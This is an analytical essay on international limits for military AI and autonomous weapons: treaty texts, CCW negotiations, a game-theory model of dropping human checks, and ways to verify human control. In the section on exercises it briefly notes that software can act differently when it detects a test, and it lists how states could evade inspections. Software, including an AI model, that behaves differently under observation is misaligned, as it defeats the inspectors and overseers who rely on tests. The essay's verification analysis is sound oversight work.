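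The main objection to vague limits is that they let governments sign the same text without settling their dispute. The dispute then returns when both sides are under attack and least inclined to believe each other. A state that trusted the agreement might even leave an oil terminal undefended. In such cases, a vague agreement could do more harm than no agreement.

A phrase can apply clearly to some cases even if its limits are unclear. No serious reading of "military objective" covers a working hospital that nobody is using for military purposes. A government accused of bombing one usually says that fighters were inside or that the bomb went astray. It disputes the facts rather than the rule, which gives investigators something definite to examine. If states in 1949 had waited until they agreed on whether every oil terminal was a military objective, they might not have had a common rule for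 hospitals either.

That answer is convincing for the clear cases, but it doesn't help people who live near the disputed ones. Software makes disputed cases easier to find, because a program has to accept or reject each target it considers, even where a treaty leaves a phrase open. Rivals could therefore write a few hundred invented cases together, run them through their own systems and compare the answers without showing each other any code. If the systems disagreed about 30 cases out of 300, diplomats could try to settle those 30 or at least warn their commanders about them. However, a government could submit a more restrained version of its software, so the results would show what it was willing to defend in public, and perhaps not what it would do in a war.

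### A monitor that two enemies share

Egypt and Israel once relied on a joint monitoring system without sharing any goal beyond avoiding a surprise attack. Under a September 1975 agreement, Israeli forces withdrew from two mountain passes in the Sinai desert, and up to 200 American civilians moved in. The Americans ran three watch stations and fields of sensors that detected vibration, sound and heat. Egypt and Israel each kept their own surveillance station in the area. If armed forces entered either pass, the Americans had to tell both governments and the United Nations.

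The system monitored one narrow limit for breaches and gave Egypt and Israel the same report, without having to weigh their interests against each other. Two rivals could build something similar today with drones and image recognition, and would avoid most of the difficulties that Arrow, Harsanyi and Critch describe.

The states would still disagree about some of the software's settings. Suppose it wrongly reports 1% of civilian lorries as military ones. If 1,000 civilian lorries a day use the roads on B's side of the line and 200 use those on A's side, the same threshold will produce ten false accusations a day against B and two against A. B might call this biased, but A would see a separate threshold for each side as biased too. The states could agree to respond to a report only by sending a joint team to look at the lorry, so that a false alarm would lead to a wasted journey rather than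 a protest.

Either side could still expel the monitors, but doing so would warn the other side. In May 1967 Egypt asked the United Nations to withdraw the peacekeepers who stood between its army and Israel's. Israel could see that the risk of war had risen, and it attacked less than three weeks later. Such a warning may itself hasten the war that the monitors were there to prevent.

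## What have states agreed, and could anyone verify it?

Governments have not agreed on any limit for military AI that would be as easy to check as the presence of tanks in the Sinai, which monitors could detect from vibrations in the ground. The law of armed conflict binds governments whatever weapons they use, but its treaties do not specify how much of a decision a person must make. The texts governments have added since 2023 are not legally binding.

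| Text | Who has accepted it | What it adds on human control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Every state, in its core treaties | Nothing specific to software | Binding |
| Expert group's elements, 2026 | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, by consensus | "Control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons | None |
| General Assembly resolutions | 163 states voted for the latest, in committee | A call to negotiate rules | None |
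| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, without China or Russia | Trained users, senior oversight, a means of deactivation | None |
| REAIM summit texts, 2023–2026 | About 60 states at first, 35 at the latest summit | General principles of human responsibility | None |

### Declarations, summits and votes

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It covers all military AI, including software that only recommends targets. States that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and to let their own defence staff audit a system's design and data. They also agree to train users to understand a system's limits and the risk of automation bias, and to keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The training could help, since it was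 the one remedy that worked in Skitka's experiments. But each state judges its own performance, and the declaration provides for no inspections.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, have lost support. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a short call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number accepted a longer blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

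American and Chinese officials also held direct talks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before their presidents' understanding on nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported that month. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. These announcements set up ways to talk but did not limit any weapon. In early December, it was unclear whether the next exchange, due by November, had taken place or would cover military systems.

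Few states vote against work on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly. A December 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names the three opponents as Belarus, North Korea and Russia. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, the 2025 resolution urged members of the weapons convention to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

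### What the expert group adopted

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980, and its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including Russia, the United States and China. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant the elements might end up in a treaty or in something weaker. The group adopted them by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented them at a meeting the following week, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

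The elements first describe the weapons they cover. In den Bosch explained in another United Nations transcript that coverage depends on a system's capabilities rather than its designers' purpose. On that reading, a missile battery with an automatic mode would be covered even when its crew fired it manually.

He also explained that, because of the phrase "specific group of targets", the description does not cover a weapon that attacks a group the planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. It does cover a weapon that is given only a category and works out which objects belong to it. An officer who sends munitions against a column of launchers on the screen has chosen the group, but one who permits attacks on any military truck in a valley until noon has given only a category. Software that only recommends targets is outside the description, so the elements would place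 no limits on Maven.

The elements require control and human judgment over the weapons they do cover, so that their use complies with the law, and specify how people exercise both. Italy's delegate said that people could do so directly or indirectly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch had asked in 2025 whether someone must always oversee a weapon while it selects and attacks targets, or could exercise control beforehand. If Italy's reading is right, the group allowed control beforehand, and an officer who sets the area, time and type of target before launch could satisfy the elements.

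The order of the words may matter too. ThePrint reported that the draft delegates discussed in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". In September the American and Turkish delegates both spoke of "control and human judgment". In the later wording, "human" describes only the judgment, so a state that wanted more freedom could argue that software may supply the control. That argument would be odd, since the elements also cover responsibility.

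Much other text was also cut in the last week. On 3 September In den Bosch removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which had dealt with manufacturing among other things. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States also removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

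In den Bosch's summary still includes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because testers can measure a weapon's reliability by counting failures in trials, but have no comparable test of whether someone could understand it.

The draft had also allowed only a human to change a weapon's targets or mission parameters, a rule that Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to keep. France's delegate later said that limits on the system making such changes were absent and needed more discussion. So it is an open question whether a munition that finds no trucks in its assigned valley may extend its search to the next valley by itself. France also wanted more work on legal reviews of modified systems, on testing and on accountability in practice.

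Türkiye joined the consensus on this text on the understanding that its elements create no new legal duties, do not require constant direct human control, and do not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. If other states take the same view, inspectors would have to work without the code and data, which would be their most informative evidence.

### Four positions

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. A better sensor might spare civilians, but Russia offered no evidence of this in its statement. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Rivals could not rely on a rule that each state defines for itself.

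The United States has likewise opposed a new binding treaty, arguing that existing law is enough. In September its delegate welcomed the elements and asked for more time to work out how that law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. She proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions and specialist subgroups. She also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they comply with the law, to build confidence. India wanted a similar exchange and warned against stigmatising new technology.

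This position is reasonable, because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and a treaty that only repeated it would take years to negotiate and add little. But existing duties fall on states and people, and some governments think this leaves gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target. States also interpret these duties differently, as they do with oil terminals. Austria's delegate warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law, and said that another mandate merely to hold discussions would solve nothing.

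The number of states on Austria's side depends on how support is measured. By September, 76 had said they were ready to begin negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Anews cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of more than 95 that spoke for a treaty in November. In the October vote in New York, 163 voted in favour, but such a vote is easy for a government to cast and does not commit it to any particular rule. Even the group of 76 includes 70 parties to the convention, which is a majority of them.

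The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle where they would not risk striking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

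The Red Cross would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon looking for that bus could strike after the bus had stopped being a lawful target, whereas a tank would still be a military object. The July draft contained neither rule, and the September cuts weakened the text further.

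These two rules would be a better basis for a treaty than a general duty of human control. Lawyers could argue for years about whether control was adequate, but whether a weapon's target profile represents a person is a narrower question. Forces that want to use autonomous weapons against infantry when jamming has cut communications links have the strongest reason to refuse, because the rules would restrict that use.

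### Two more years

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. On 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that advocacy groups blamed the obstruction mostly on Russia. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States and Israel also opposed the proposal.

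Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they accepted "develop" instead. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form for the instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". That is true, but the same states that blocked a negotiation in 2026 could block a protocol in 2028.

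Supporters could seek a treaty in another forum, and Stop Killer Robots has pointed to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments also went outside the weapons convention to agree treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had produced too little. Both treaties led their members to destroy large stockpiles and made the weapons harder to defend in public.

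Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, because Russia had never joined and they feared it would attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, the United States or Israel would put its members under the same pressure to leave. It might still be worth having, since it could curb exports and police use among its members, but it would not reassure a state that faces one of those three in war.

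### Why a state might drop its checks

An invented game illustrates that pressure. States A and B each decide whether to keep human checks on their weapons or drop them for speed. Higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | B keeps its checks | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops them | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its checks, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops them, A gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. A therefore does better by dropping its checks, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both drop their checks and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept them.

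The game so far leaves out what unchecked weapons do to their owner. Suppose that dropping the checks also costs the state that does it an amount *c*, in aircraft shot down by its own missiles, attacks that nobody ordered, and crises it did not want. Dropping then pays only if

4 − *c* > 3 when the rival keeps its checks, and 2 − *c* > 1 when the rival drops them.

Both conditions reduce to *c* < 1. If *c* is 1.5, a state that drops its checks gets 2.5 instead of 3, or 0.5 instead of 1. Each state should then keep its checks whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty.

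Much of the disagreement over military AI is about the size of *c*, which nobody has measured. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show that it is above zero. Hegseth's case for faster approval implies that it is small. *c* is probably above 1 for software that could start a war by mistake and below 1 for a gun that shoots down mortar rounds over a base, so states are likely to keep some checks and drop others.

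A state may also underestimate *c*. Suppose *c* is 1.5, but half the harm falls on civilians in a third country whom the government ignores. The government counts only 0.75, expects 3.25 or 1.25 from dropping its checks, and drops them. The same happens if near misses stay secret and its generals never learn how often the software fails.

This gives even a selfish state a reason to tell its rival about its own accidents. If A keeps its checks, it gets 3 when B does too and only 1 when B doesn't, so A gains by convincing B that *c* is high. American officials publicly described their warhead locks in 1962, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would fit similar ones. But B may suspect a trick to slow it down, so A would have to share enough detail for B's engineers to reproduce the fault.

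Where *c* is small, states need some way to catch a cheat. Suppose that A and B agree to keep their checks, and that each will drop them for good once it discovers that the other has done so. If A cheats from the start and B takes *k* years to notice, A gets 4 a year for *k* years and 2 a year afterwards. Over *n* years, cheating beats honesty if

4*k* + 2(*n* − *k*) > 3*n*, which means *k* > *n*/2.

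In a rivalry that both states expect to last ten years, cheating would leave a state worse off if inspectors exposed it within two years, but not if they took six. A government that expects war within months has almost no time left to benefit from the agreement, so even quick detection might not deter it from cheating.

### What an inspector could see

Arms inspectors have usually counted physical objects, such as missile silos, which take months to build and are visible to satellites. Human control depends on software and procedure, so two drones that look identical may differ only in whether they wait for an operator's approval. An army could show an inspector a drone running software that requires approval, then install the other version by radio that evening.

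Physical evidence can disprove human control more easily than it can prove it. If an inspector opens a captured drone and finds no radio receiver, nobody could have recalled it after launch. If it has one, someone may or may not have used it. A drone that manoeuvres onto a moving vehicle where jamming has cut every link was probably steering itself, but a person might still have chosen the vehicle before the link failed.

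Five measures could add to this evidence.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Secrets it exposes | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected decision logs | Who approved a strike, when, and on what information | Sources, targets and the pace of operations | Record a false approval, or use a second system without a log |
| Observed exercises | Whether crews can question and stop the weapon under pressure | Tactics and the system's weak points | Use different settings in war |
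| Inspection of command posts | Staff numbers, displays and controls | Locations, layout and communications | Move the work elsewhere, or change the software later |
| Incident hotline | The other side's account of an unexpected event | Little beyond what the caller chooses to admit | Lie, or fail to answer |
| Joint investigation | What failed in one particular strike | Sensor data, software faults and orders | Withhold or destroy evidence |

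Decision logs come closest to recording human control itself. To stop a force from rewriting its log after a scandal, a program can turn each record into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the record. Adding random data to each record first prevents anyone from working out its contents from the hash. The force would give the hashes to a neutral body every day and keep the records itself. If a rival later complained about a strike, the force would show the neutral body only the record of that strike, and the body would check it against the hash.

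This method proves only that nobody has changed the record since that day. It doesn't prove that an officer, rather than a script, pressed "approve", or that the officer read anything first. A force could also leave strikes out of the log. But the side that was hit knows where many of the strikes landed, so it could choose which ones to check. If 5% of the strikes had no recorded approval, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of these about 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95% of the time. Few armies would open such records during a war, so logs would mostly deter commanders who expect to face questions afterwards.

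Exercises let observers see whether a crew can actually use its authority. Observers could ask for a bus to drive up beside the target and time how long the crew takes to stop the attack. But software can behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years during emissions tests. States can also avoid having to invite observers. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, a country must invite observers to exercises involving 13,000 troops or more. Russia declared 12,700 for its Zapad exercise in 2017, and NATO officials thought the true figure was far higher.

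Inspectors at a command post would learn little about the software by looking at screens. They could compute a hash of the installed program and check on a later visit whether it had changed, but legitimate updates would also change it, and the hash would not show what the program does. Counting the officers who review attacks may be more useful. Twenty officers on an eight-hour shift have 9,600 minutes in total, so if their force made 4,800 attacks in that time, they could have spent at most two minutes on each attack on average. A state could bring in extra officers for the visit, but training and paying enough of them to keep up the pretence would cost almost as much as employing real reviewers.

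Of the five, a hotline probably offers the most benefit for the effort, although it verifies nothing. If a drone crosses a border because its navigation has failed, the state that launched it could call within minutes, say where it is heading and invite the other side to shoot it down. That could prevent retaliation, and the offer is more convincing than an apology. But a hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

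Joint investigation could reveal the most about a single failure, because engineers from both sides could compare the logs with the wreckage, but it also depends most on goodwill. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, the Soviet Union secretly recovered the flight recorders and denied having them. Russia released them only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Rivals could make concealment harder by agreeing beforehand who keeps copies of which data, and that refusing to produce them will count against a state.

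The expert group could start on some of this in 2027 without deciding whether its instrument will be binding. The American and Indian requests for exchanges of practice overlap with what treaty supporters want, and delegates have already begun working through hypothetical cases. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops during the final session where they could discuss realistic scenarios. Next, each government could usefully describe one of its own failures and what it changed afterwards. Even without the source code or the location, other armies would learn something about the size of *c*.
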